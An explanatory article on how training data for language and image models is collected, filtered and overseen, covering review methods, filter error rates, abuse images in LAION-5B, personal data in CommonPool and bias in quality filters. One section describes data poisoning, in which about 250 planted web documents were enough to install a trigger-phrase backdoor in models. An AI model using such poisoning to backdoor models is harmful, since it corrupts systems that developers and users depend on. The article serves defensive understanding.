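# Human Oversight of Automated Data Collection and Curation for Machine Learning

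## How training data is produced, and where people can check it

A machine-learning model learns from examples, called its training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Models that also handle images learn from pictures paired with text as well. Developers need so much data that software does nearly all of the gathering, sorting and discarding. Language models now write part of the text too, and since 2026 coding agents have been able to pick the data, train a model on it, look at the result and pick again. Human oversight means that people can see and change what the software does to the data.

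The *candidate pool* is the collected material before any selection. The *data recipe* (also called a data policy or a selection algorithm) is the full set of rules that turns the pool into a training set. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits such rules into a utility function $v$, which assigns each item $x$ a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide what to do with the item. For example, a complete rule could be "Keep $x$ if $v(x) > 0.9$", where $v(x)$ might be the estimated probability that $x$ is a Wikipedia article. Much of oversight is knowing who chose $v$ and who chose the threshold. A rule or model that can only keep or reject each item is a *filter*, and the items it removes are its *rejects*, which normally nobody reads. If the mechanism can also repeat an item, the survey calls it mixing.

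### From web page to training set

The first step is choosing sources, which people still mostly do. They work from the developer's aims and legal limits to produce a list of sites, archives and existing datasets. A single decision about a source can determine whether millions of pages are included. For example, the project described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) collected text for a Dutch language model but left out Wikipedia, because its share-alike licence might bind any commercial model trained on it.

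Crawling turns the list into raw files, and fixed rules decide what the crawler may fetch. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the Allen Institute for AI collected data for its open language model of that name. The institute's crawler for academic PDFs obeyed robots.txt (the file in which a website lists what crawlers may take), stayed out of paywalled pages and collected 238 million unique documents. For ordinary web pages, the institute started from Common Crawl, a public web archive that grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to Albalak and colleagues. Common Crawl also respects robots.txt. But van Oort and colleagues point out that EU law lets site owners opt out in other machine-readable ways, and they knew of no tool that recognised all of these with an acceptable error rate.

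In text extraction, a parsing program selects which parts of each page in a raw file count as text and returns them as plain text. This step can also lose whole documents. When the institute's PDF reader failed on a page, a cruder tool processed it instead, and any document that needed the cruder tool for more than 1 page in 250 was excluded from the corpus.

Deduplication and filtering come next, in either order, and the early steps use fixed rules. *Olmo 3* started with 252.6 billion web documents and applied blocklists of spam and adult sites, limits on length, symbols and repetition, and a language detector. These filters removed 213.8 billion documents, leaving 38.8 billion, before any classifier scored the quality of the writing. Removing exact copies then left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and trimming repeated passages left 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026), another web corpus,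 removed exact copies first, going from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then used a blocklist to reach 39.1 billion.

Trained models do the finer filtering. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). Rules filtered its data first, followed by two fine-tuned language models, because fixed rules miss nuances of quality. To filter PDFs for private information, the Allen Institute had one language model read the first page of each document and a smaller one read the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document. The type matters because an employer's name is harmless in a conference paper but private in a bank statement. Human annotators worked out, over several attempts, which types of document nobody means to publish. The models then applied these categories to the whole pool and removed 4.9%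 of it.

Labelling attaches tags to documents without changing them, and small classifiers usually choose the tags. The institute's classifiers sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, making 480 bins. The quality classifier was trained to distinguish collections of chat transcripts and Reddit explanations from ordinary web text, so a page scores well if it resembles those collections. Some small classifiers learn from a larger model, which in turn learned from a modest amount of human work. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 Chinese samples graded by people. A language model that labels or grades data in place of a person is called an *LLM judge*.

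To produce synthetic data, a model writes new text from seed material, such as a web page or a maths problem, and another program, often an LLM judge, decides whether the text is good enough. In *Autodata* (2026), the generator revises its output in response to the judge's feedback. The first and by far the largest training stage of *Olmo 3* used no synthetic text, but in the second stage, which targets maths, code and similar skills, the sources marked as synthetic add up to about 57.5 billion of 99.95 billion tokens.

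Mixing sets how much of each labelled group of data to use. The institute trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, fitted a regression that predicts test results from the proportions, and took the mixture with the best prediction. Test results like these are *proxy scores*, easily obtained measurements that stand in for what the developer wants from the data. The chosen mixture used far more science and software text than is naturally found on the web. In a check with larger models, it improved results on average but made them slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. People chose the tests, and their choice affected the mixture. When the team switched to a test suite that favoured coding, the procedure produced a mixture that favoured coding.

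Training on the finished dataset produces a model, and the model's scores are used to revise the data recipe. A *curation agent*, a language model with tools that writes data recipes, runs them and revises them without step-by-step instruction, can run this whole cycle by itself. *Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that uses a judge's grades instead of a training run. Each round has four roles, all filled by models rather than people. One model reads 100 documents to find faults, another writes cleaning instructions, a third cleans 500 documents and a fourth grades 50 of them. After 30 rounds, the best-scoring instructions were applied to the full pool of 672 billion tokens across eight categories. Agents can also run the training itself, but *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that even the strongest models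 show recurring bad habits when they do, serious enough that the team added guidance while the agents worked.

### Why nobody reads it all

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used an agent to search for good subsets of ClimbMix, a public English corpus from NVIDIA that they count at 553,155,584 documents. Their system is different from the Autodata described above. At one minute per document, reading the whole corpus would take about 9.2 million hours, or some 4,600 working years of 2,000 hours. That is a fast reading pace, because ClimbMix contains 400 billion tokens, or about 720 per document, which is somewhere over 500 words. Reading only the 14,374,266 documents that the agent's budget allowed would take one person about 120 working years at the same pace.

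A rich company could, in principle, hire 4,600 people for a year to read ClimbMix. But ClimbMix has already been heavily filtered, so finding out what filters remove requires reading documents from before filtering. At the same pace, reading the 252.6 billion documents at the start of the Olmo 3 pipeline would take 2.1 million working years.

Language models can read at that scale and increasingly do, but someone has to check whether they read well. So people have to review either a tiny part of the material or only the rules. Which decisions need a person, and what makes that person's check effective?

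### Four kinds of check

Suppose a small team has collected one million English web pages from local news sites and hobby forums, and wants to keep private information about living people out of its training set.

In an *item review*, a person decides about one item. For example, a filter flags a forum post that gives a man's name, his town and his diagnosis, and a team member reads the post and deletes it. An item can also be a whole website. To be certain of the licences of their web text, van Oort and colleagues ranked websites by volume and checked by hand the licence of each site with more than 250,000 words. They kept only the text that passed, 37 million words.

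In a *sample audit*, people read a random sample to estimate the state of the whole pool. The team draws 400 pages from its million, finds private information in four, and estimates that about 1% of the pool contains private information. The Dutch project audited its removal of personal data by reading 100 documents. The readers found harmless text that the software had replaced by mistake and no personal data that it had missed, but the project's team warns that 100 documents are too few to rule out misses.

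In a *recipe review*, a person reads the rules and their effects instead of the individual items. Suppose one of the team's rules drops every page with a low score for "English". A reviewer lists the rejected pages by site, sees that a forum written largely in Scots is missing from the data, and lowers the threshold. A similar problem arose in the Dutch corpus, where the language filter tended to score dialects as less Dutch. Before running the filters on each full dataset, the evaluators looked at examples just above and below the cut-offs and adjusted the cut-offs for that dataset.

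A *gate* is a point that data cannot pass until a named person approves it. The imaginary team's training program cannot open the finished dataset until the data lead signs. She asks for its *provenance*, the record of where each page came from and what the software did to it, and refuses to sign because 40,000 pages have none. Van Oort and colleagues ran a risk analysis at this point, which could still lead them to reject an entire collection and also influenced how often the collections that passed would appear in training. For data that agents choose, *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) recommends something similar, treating the output as a candidate until it has had human or programmatic review. Allowing programmatic review means that a program can pass a dataset that no person has looked at.

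The checks differ in how much data they affect. Reviewing an item corrects one post, while changing a threshold can add or remove a million pages, and can as easily make the dataset worse as better.

### Deciding and watching

Suppose another member of the team sees on a dashboard that the filter has begun to reject 90% of one newspaper's pages. She oversees the job if she can stop it, but not if she can only raise the problem at a Thursday meeting, after most of the newspaper's pages have been rejected. *Humanwashing* (2026) draws on older research into automation to separate an information loop from a control loop, and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" hides which of them a person is in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and a team member who has to wait for the meeting can only monitor.

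The same person can be an observer at one stage of a system and a decision-maker at another. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which agents choose which data strategies to try, while a monitor shows a human researcher whether the machines are running and what resources are free. At the end, the researcher reviews the winning strategy, along with test results the agents never saw, and decides whether to adopt it. Because the agents have already made every choice of direction, this review depends heavily on how much of their reasoning the researcher can recover from the final strategy.

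A signature does not establish oversight either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person whose approval a process needs in order to run is part of that process, and that oversight belongs to someone who can intervene in a process that would run without them. On this view, an approval step does not count as oversight merely because a person performs it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) holds more bluntly that routine approval provides no oversight at all. That seems right for a data lead who approves forty datasets in a morning, but too strict for one who can see the provenance and is free to refuse. To protect that freedom, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires that overriding the system not harm the reviewer's career.

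### Counting a filter's mistakes

Someone with the authority to change a filter still needs to know how often it is wrong. Suppose the imaginary team knows the correct decision for each of the one million pages and compares those decisions with the ones the privacy filter made.

| | Private information | No private information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rejects | 9,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
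| Filter keeps | 1,000 | 972,000 | 973,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of items that have the property the team is looking for, here 10,000 in a million, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, here 9,000 of 27,000, or 33%. *Recall* is the share of bad items that the filter flags, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. Accuracy is nearly useless here because the filter classifies 98.1% of pages correctly, while a filter that kept everything would classify 99% correctly.

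Precision depends heavily on the base rate $b$. With recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of harmless pages that the filter flags (here 18,000 of 990,000, about 1.8%),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

If the team runs the same filter on a cleaner pool, where only one page in a thousand contains private information, precision falls below 5%, so a reviewer opens about 21 flagged pages for each real case.

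Precision is also much easier to measure than recall, because the flagged pile is small and already at hand. For *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025), a similarity check flagged 236 training examples as possible copies of a textbook. The team read all 236 and removed 140, a precision of about 59%. Those readings give no information about recall, because a copied passage that scored just under the cut-off would not have been in the pile. In the imaginary project, one person could spend 450 hours, or a few months, reading the whole reject pile without finding any of the 1,000 private pages headed into training. Those pages are among the 973,000 that the filter kept, about one in every thousand.

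## What automated collection lets in: illegal, private and planted material

The imaginary team's pool held 10,000 pages of private information before any filter ran, because the crawler had no rule against fetching them. A crawler starts from a list of web addresses, fetches each page and adds the links on that page to its list. Its rules mostly cover whether it has fetched an address before, how often it may visit one site, which file types to accept, and whether robots.txt allows the visit. When an agent collects data with a search tool, a language model reads each page and can reject it, but the model applies the criteria in its instructions. If those mention only relevance and quality, a leaked medical record that is relevant and well written goes into the pool.

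Adding "take only lawful material" to the collection rules would not help much, because a file rarely contains enough information to apply that rule. A résumé looks the same whether its owner posted it publicly or a recruitment site leaked it, and a page written to corrupt a model can look like any other page. People have to get the missing facts from other sources, and who needs to do this depends on the kind of harm.

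### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022 as an open counterpart to the private collections that companies used to train image models. Each of its 5.85 billion entries holds an image's web address, a text and a few scores, but not the image itself, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the images from those addresses.

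To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, searched Common Crawl for images with alt text, the description that a web page provides for people who cannot see the picture. About 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images, and software discarded tiny files and texts of fewer than five characters. The team then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image into a vector $i$ and a text into a vector $t$, and computed for each pair the cosine similarity

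$$\frac{i \cdot t}{\lVert i \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert},$$

which is higher the better the text fits the picture. English pairs needed at least 0.28 and all others 0.26. Around 90% of some 50 billion images failed.

An illegal image with an accurate description passes this test. The team also used CLIP to look for illegal content, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each image was pornographic or sexualised. It flagged about 3% of the images. Schuhmann and colleagues kept these in the dataset, with their scores, so that each user could decide whether to exclude them. They advised against using the dataset in deployed products, but nothing enforced this advice, and developers of commercial image generators, including Stable Diffusion, trained on parts of the dataset.

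In September 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory began looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Their chief technologist, David Thiel, described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team sent image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known abuse images. By default the service accepted five addresses a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. The team therefore started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely pornographic, and widened the search from there. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such images, checked the matches. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained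 on Child Abuse*, the researchers themselves viewed no abuse content.

Thiel (2023) published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the researchers counted 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. Neither number estimates the total. About 30% of the addresses the team checked were already dead, though they may have worked when developers downloaded the pictures for training. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the total was two to five times what the team had found.

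### Why staff should not go looking

Public chats show that LAION's leaders knew by 2021 that abuse images might get into their data, 404 Media reports. Thiel attributes the delay in confirming this to the law. People are not allowed to search for abuse images, he told Hendrix, and anyone who comes across one has to report it, so the evidence never got beyond anecdotes.

Reviewing a random sample would have failed even if the law had allowed it. The 1,008 confirmed images were about one in 5.8 million entries, so a team that looked at 10,000 random pictures would almost certainly have found none and might have concluded that the dataset was clean. If an untrained employee had found one, they would have been looking at a picture of a child being abused, possibly without knowing they had a legal duty to act.

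Matching files against a list of known abuse material avoids all of this but still depends on human judgement. At the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of such material, analysts review an image or video at least three times before its fingerprint goes on the list that companies receive. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Software can therefore apply the decisions of a small number of trained people with legal authority to billions of files. Thiel argues that LAION could have removed every known abuse image during the crawl if it had consulted a child safety organisation. Instead it relied on CLIP and a list of unwanted words, some of which named legal categories that an image model has not learned to recognise.

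A list cannot contain an image that no analyst has seen. To find new material, the Stanford team ran a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent its top results to the Canadian centre. Such a classifier can only flag candidates, and an authorised person has to make the decision.

### The cleaned re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, as the findings became public. Cleaning it was difficult because copies were in public repositories that record every change, so an update that removed only the illegal links would have publicly identified them. Thiel said this ended his early hope that finding and removing the images would solve the problem.

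LAION's announcement of Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024) describes how it concealed which links were illegal by removing many legal ones as well. The organisation obtained 16.2 million fingerprints of images and links from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the Canadian centre, plus a further list from Thiel. It compared these with the fingerprints it already had for its own images and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It then combined the old pornography scores with keyword filters to remove other entries, about 65 million from one version and 176 million from a stricter one. Anyone who compares the old and new datasets therefore finds a long list of mostly legal links. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading the dataset.

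LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. The first point is fair as far as dead links go. The second is weaker, because the comparison used exact fingerprints, which change completely if anyone crops or re-saves a picture. LAION's log also shows that a developer using only the Canadian centre's list of 14 million fingerprints would have missed about half of the links LAION eventually removed. That list produced 1,129 matches, so at least 1,107 of the 2,236 came only from other lists, above all Thiel's list of 3,114 fingerprints.

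PhotoDNA uses perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly. The user has to choose how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match, and a loose threshold also matches innocent pictures.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 NCMEC received more than a million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material connected with AI, up from 67,000 the year before. Most came from Amazon. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (January 2026), which republished a Bloomberg investigation, reported that nearly all of Amazon's reports concerned data it had gathered from outside sources to train its models. Amazon had removed the material before training.

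Until then, much of the public had thought the reports showed a flood of AI-generated abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames this misunderstanding on the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox that companies ticked for quite different things. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, and said none of its reports involved a generated image.

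The January story has since needed correcting. Amazon had people review the flagged material and, according to its transparency report for 2025, 4,376 of the 1,098,047 images and videos were abuse material. The other 99.60% were false positives, and the company retracted those reports. Precision was therefore about 0.4%, or one true case in 251, compared with 33% for the hypothetical privacy filter. These are Amazon's own figures, and they cover only what its scan flagged.

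Amazon had deliberately set a loose matching threshold to miss as little as possible. That was reasonable for protecting the training data, because the company scanned billions of items and so discarded fewer than one harmless item in a thousand. But Amazon used the same threshold for reporting crimes, which was a poor choice because every false report takes up the time of people who are trying to find children in danger. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports also lacked the file, its fingerprint and any account of where it came from. Investigators could do nothing with them. Amazon brought in human reviewers only after it had sent the reports. It has now given NCMEC the addresses of the 4,376 confirmed items, and NCMEC noted better reports from the company in early 2026.

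The material does still turn up in web data, though Amazon found thousands of cases rather than a million. How much other developers find is less clear. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had found potential abuse material, which they reported. Meta and Anthropic said that they scan too, and Anthropic said it had reported nothing from its training data. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful of reports". Yet NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published two months later, counts more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in AI training data besides Amazon's. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the report does not name the companies.

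### Personal data in CommonPool

Matching does not work for private information, because no organisation keeps a list of everyone's. The clearest measurements come from DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its makers built it from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022 and released it in April 2023 for academic research. They warned that it very probably contained sensitive data and supplied software that blurs faces by default when a user downloads the images.

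Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million pairs, in April 2025. A text-recognition program extracted any writing in the pictures. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that detects personal information such as names, addresses and card numbers, then searched that writing and the captions. Presidio flagged far too much, including random strings of digits that it wrongly flagged as bank accounts. The researchers used it and keyword searches only to find candidates, and counted an item only after a person had inspected it.

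They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, including some documents that belonged to children. Scaling up from the sample, they estimate that the full dataset includes at least 136,000 images of résumés whose owners they could find online, and at least 100 million images of real faces that the blurring software misses.

Face blurring can work roughly as measured and still fail at scale. The dataset's makers had tested their face detector and reported a recall of 90.53%, so they knew that it missed about one face in eleven in the test. Across billions of pictures, that rate leaves an enormous number of people unblurred. Among the researchers' hand-checked examples, 20 of the 139 pictures that showed a face beside a full name and the person's religion, race or sexual orientation had no blurring mark, which suggests a similar or worse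 miss rate, though the sample is small. Users can also switch the blurring off, and because the marks are coordinates, they make every detected face easier to extract.

All these figures are minimums, because the searches worked mainly in English and a tool like Presidio misses private facts that follow no fixed pattern. Searching this way is still much better than having staff browse. The estimated 136,000 résumés come to about one image in 94,000, so a person looking through a few thousand would probably see none. Careless inspection can also do harm by showing a person's documents to more strangers. Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server and altered the details of every example they published.

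An audit can find passports in the data, but it cannot determine whether anyone may use a particular photograph. One picture shows a couple at a queer event, and its caption names a high-school student. The student had supplied the photo and given an interview for a news article. The student had probably agreed to appear in the article, but nobody had asked about using the photo to train a model.

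Privacy law treats publicly available personal data differently by jurisdiction. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data even if it is already public, and requires a legal basis and a stated purpose for using it. The laws of California and Oregon exempt much "publicly available" information. The same résumé can therefore be protected in one place and exempt in another, regardless of its privacy filter score. Before the crawl, while it is still easy to exclude a whole class of websites, a lawyer has to decide which laws apply and for what purpose the developer may collect data. Filters can then catch some of what gets through.

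Without such a decision, people whose information is in a dataset have to find it and get it removed themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, offers a tool for finding and removing one's own information, but people first have to suspect that it is there. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

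### What counts as permission

A website's permission to collect its pages is separate from the consent of the people who appear on them. Sites usually state what they permit in a robots.txt file, but a crawler complies only if its developer programmed it to. Hong and colleagues note that robots.txt is not legally enforceable and that site owners have accused AI crawlers of ignoring it.

A later change to robots.txt also does not stop downloads of pictures already listed in CommonPool. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, but the snapshots behind CommonPool end in 2022, and many owners began to shut out AI crawlers only in 2023. The program that downloads CommonPool's pictures respects tags on individual images but does not check a site's current robots.txt. If an owner changed that file in 2023 but did not also tag thousands of pictures one by one, the program can still download them, even though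 nobody decided to overrule the owner. Owners who blocked access did better. In the 2025 download, 21.4% of links failed, and 19.0% of those failures were refusals of permission, or about 4% of all links.

A login is a barrier to a crawler that has no account, but less of one to an agent working in an employee's browser or with a company's password, which can reach pages meant for a few readers. The fact that software could open a file is therefore poor evidence that it had permission to take it. Terms of use are written in ordinary prose, which a rule-based crawler cannot interpret, and they can forbid scraping on a site whose robots.txt allows it. A language model can read them, but whether they bind the developer is a legal question, and the developer is responsible for the result.

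*Source approval* puts these matters to a person before collection starts. The approver assesses a website or archive as a whole, checking who runs it, what its terms allow, whose information it holds, and whether access needs an account. The Dutch team did this for copyright when it checked website licences by hand for its public corpus. One decision can cover millions of pages, so a person can make it with some care. The approver should set an expiry date, because owners change their minds, and decide again if the developer wants to use the data for a new purpose.

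### Planted documents

Some people may put material on the web to change the models trained on it, which is called data poisoning. One aim is to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack. For example, if an attack needed one document in 10,000, an attacker would have to plant tens of thousands of pages to affect a dataset of several hundred million documents.

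Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor across these sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. In smaller experiments, the team varied the ratio of planted to clean data and the order in which the planted documents appeared. They also found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage in which developers adapt a trained model.

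At ClimbMix's average of about 720 tokens per document, the largest dataset in the study would contain about 360 million documents, and the 250 planted ones would make up about one in every 1.4 million. Reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 documents would miss every planted one more than 99 times in 100.

The result has limits when applied to current systems. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and its 260 billion training tokens are about an eightieth of the 20.7 trillion used for JoyAI-LLM Flash. The number of documents an attack needs may stay the same at that scale, but the experiments did not test it. The main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents or fail to survive later training. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outside attacker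 would first have to get them crawled and past the filters. Souly and colleagues therefore write that such attacks "may be easier" than people believed, and call for more work on defences. The evidence supports little more than that, but it is enough to rule out the idea that a large quantity of clean data dilutes the danger.

Because planted documents are so few and may look ordinary, the useful questions are who can write to a site and whether a stranger could add or alter 250 pages without an editor noticing. The answers differ greatly between a publisher's archive and an open forum, even if their pages score equally well for quality. An approver can accept the archive and hold the forum back, or admit only pages from before a certain date. Checking the source works less well for illegal images, since Stanford found that some of the known abuse material in LAION-5B came from mainstream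 social media sites, which an approver might well have accepted.

Approval also has to be tied to the content the approver saw, which a dataset of links does not guarantee. Whoever controls an address can replace the picture there after the dataset is released. In early 2023, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied this kind of poisoning, LAION computed a fingerprint for every image in LAION-5B so that users could reject any picture that had since changed. A year later, LAION matched the same fingerprints against the child protection lists.

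Developers who use only approved sources get far less data. The Dutch team's 37 million approved words are roughly one five-thousandth of the text in the largest poisoning experiment. A developer who wants trillions of tokens will take most of them from sites nobody has examined and will rely on automated filters for the rest of the protection.

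## What automated filters throw away

Much of what filters reject is spam, repeated text and mismatched captions. But they also reject good material, and more of it from some groups of people than from others. A developer who never looks at the rejected material can lose most of one community's writing without noticing.

### How a quality filter works

Developers who want "high-quality" text rarely define the term. Instead, they collect examples and train a classifier to recognise similar text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3, following OpenAI's published description. Many later filters use the same steps.

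The developer starts by choosing reference texts, which is the largest value judgement in the procedure. The researchers took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of e-books and OpenWebText as good examples, and 240 million words at random from Common Crawl as bad examples. OpenWebText gathers pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, and 1% of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, with big British and American news outlets at the top. The "bad" examples are ordinary web pages of mixed quality, so the classifier learns to tell a few prestigious sources from everything else.

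The next step is training. This classifier uses logistic regression, which gives every word and short phrase a weight and adds up the weights for a page:

$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ counts the words and phrases on the page, $w$ holds their weights and $b$ is a constant. The training software sets the weights, so no person decides that the word "I" should count against a page. The rebuilt filter classified 91.7% of unseen text correctly, but this figure measures how well it can tell which pile a text came from, not whether the writing is good.

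The classifier then scores every page in the pool on a single scale. Gururangan and colleagues scored 10,000 opinion pieces from school newspapers and separated the effects of topic, style and length. Pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport 25 points higher. First- or second-person pronouns lowered a score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Ranking all pages together therefore usually places an election column above a restaurant review.

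Finally, the developer sets a threshold that determines how much text to discard. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that the best share to keep depends on how much computing power the developer has, so the same page can be worth keeping for one developer and not for another. It also reports that quality classifiers help because they remove the worst text, not because the text they keep resembles the reference texts. This weakens the case for treating the reference texts as a standard of good writing.

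Some newer filters replace reference texts with an LLM judge. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers write a definition of good data and ask a model to grade pages against it. The value judgement is then in the wording of the definition, where a reviewer can at least read it.

### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

A blocklist filter rejects any text that contains a word on a list. Google built its web corpus C4 using the best-known blocklist, a set of mostly sexual terms from the image company Shutterstock. Whoever writes the list decides what is offensive, and the filter ignores context, so it can reject a sex education page as well as pornography.

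A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It can take some context into account, but it also learns the labellers' ideas of what sounds abusive. Two such classifiers can disagree widely. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that the widely used tool profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma corpus's classifier had flagged. They also found that "married to" was one of the five entries in a hate-speech list that matched web text most often.

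For the same study, they surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the ways of removing harmful text into eight types, from blocklists and banned websites to hand-picked sources. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any. Outsiders can audit only the filters that developers publish, so all the evidence below comes from open filters or reconstructions.

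### The first audits

Gururangan and colleagues examined whose writing the GPT-3 filter scored highly. They collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched each school with census data on its area. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools or from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not track other measures of quality, such as literary awards or the factual reliability of news outlets. All the schools used the same website template, so they do not represent American schools in general, but comparing them is still informative.

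Web crawls do not record who wrote a page, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location from it. They paired each "about" page with another page from the same site and ran ten quality and language filters. When they removed the 10% of pages that the GPT-3-style filter scored lowest, they lost 33% of the pages by home inspectors. When they kept only the top 10%, 38% of the pages by news correspondents remained. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to Eastern Asia as pages linked to Northern Europe, partly because detectors make mistakes on foreign names and pages in two languages.

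*AboutMe* found that the filters it tested did not always favour the powerful. Nearly all of them kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, even within the same topic, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would rather stay out of training data, so rejecting their pages does not always harm them.

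Hong, Kohno and colleagues (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) audited the CLIP filter for image-text data. They took 12.8 million pairs from DataComp CommonPool and kept the 30% whose text best matched the picture, as the dataset's makers had done. Captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. In a sample of 100,000 pictures, Amazon's face-analysis software found about 11,000 with exactly one face. It labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after, though the pass rates for the two groups differed by only 3.8 percentage points.

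These labels are a program's guesses, and the researchers warn that the result is only a correlation. Some groups may appear more often on sites with careful captions, for example. Images that CLIP associated with Black faces passed most often, followed by those it associated with white faces and then Asian faces.

### How an accurate filter can halve a dialect

A developer who measures only overall accuracy can easily miss a gap in pass rates. Suppose the imaginary team from earlier sections runs a quality filter on its million pages. Most are in mainstream English, 50,000 are in Scots, and four out of five pages in each group are worth keeping. The numbers in this table are invented.

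| | Mainstream English | Scots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the pool | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pages worth keeping | 760,000 | 40,000 | 800,000 |
| Pages the filter keeps | 760,000 (80%) | 20,000 (40%) | 780,000 |
| Correct decisions | 890,000 (94%) | 28,000 (56%) | 918,000 (92%) |
| Share of the pool | 95% | 5% | |
| Share of the final corpus | 97.4% | 2.6% | |

The filter is right 92% of the time, yet it cuts the share of Scots almost in half. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the pool, and the filter keeps a fraction $k$ of that group and $K$ of everything else, the group's share of the final corpus is

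$$p' = \frac{p\,k}{p\,k + (1-p)\,K}.$$

For a small group this is close to $p \times k/K$, here 5% times one half. Real pipelines run several filters in a row. A second filter with the same pass rates would reduce Scots to about 1.3%.

### African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for this kind of loss in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many African Americans. They used a classifier to find AAL in 12 open training corpora, where it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages that an automated grader picked out of FineWeb, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share.

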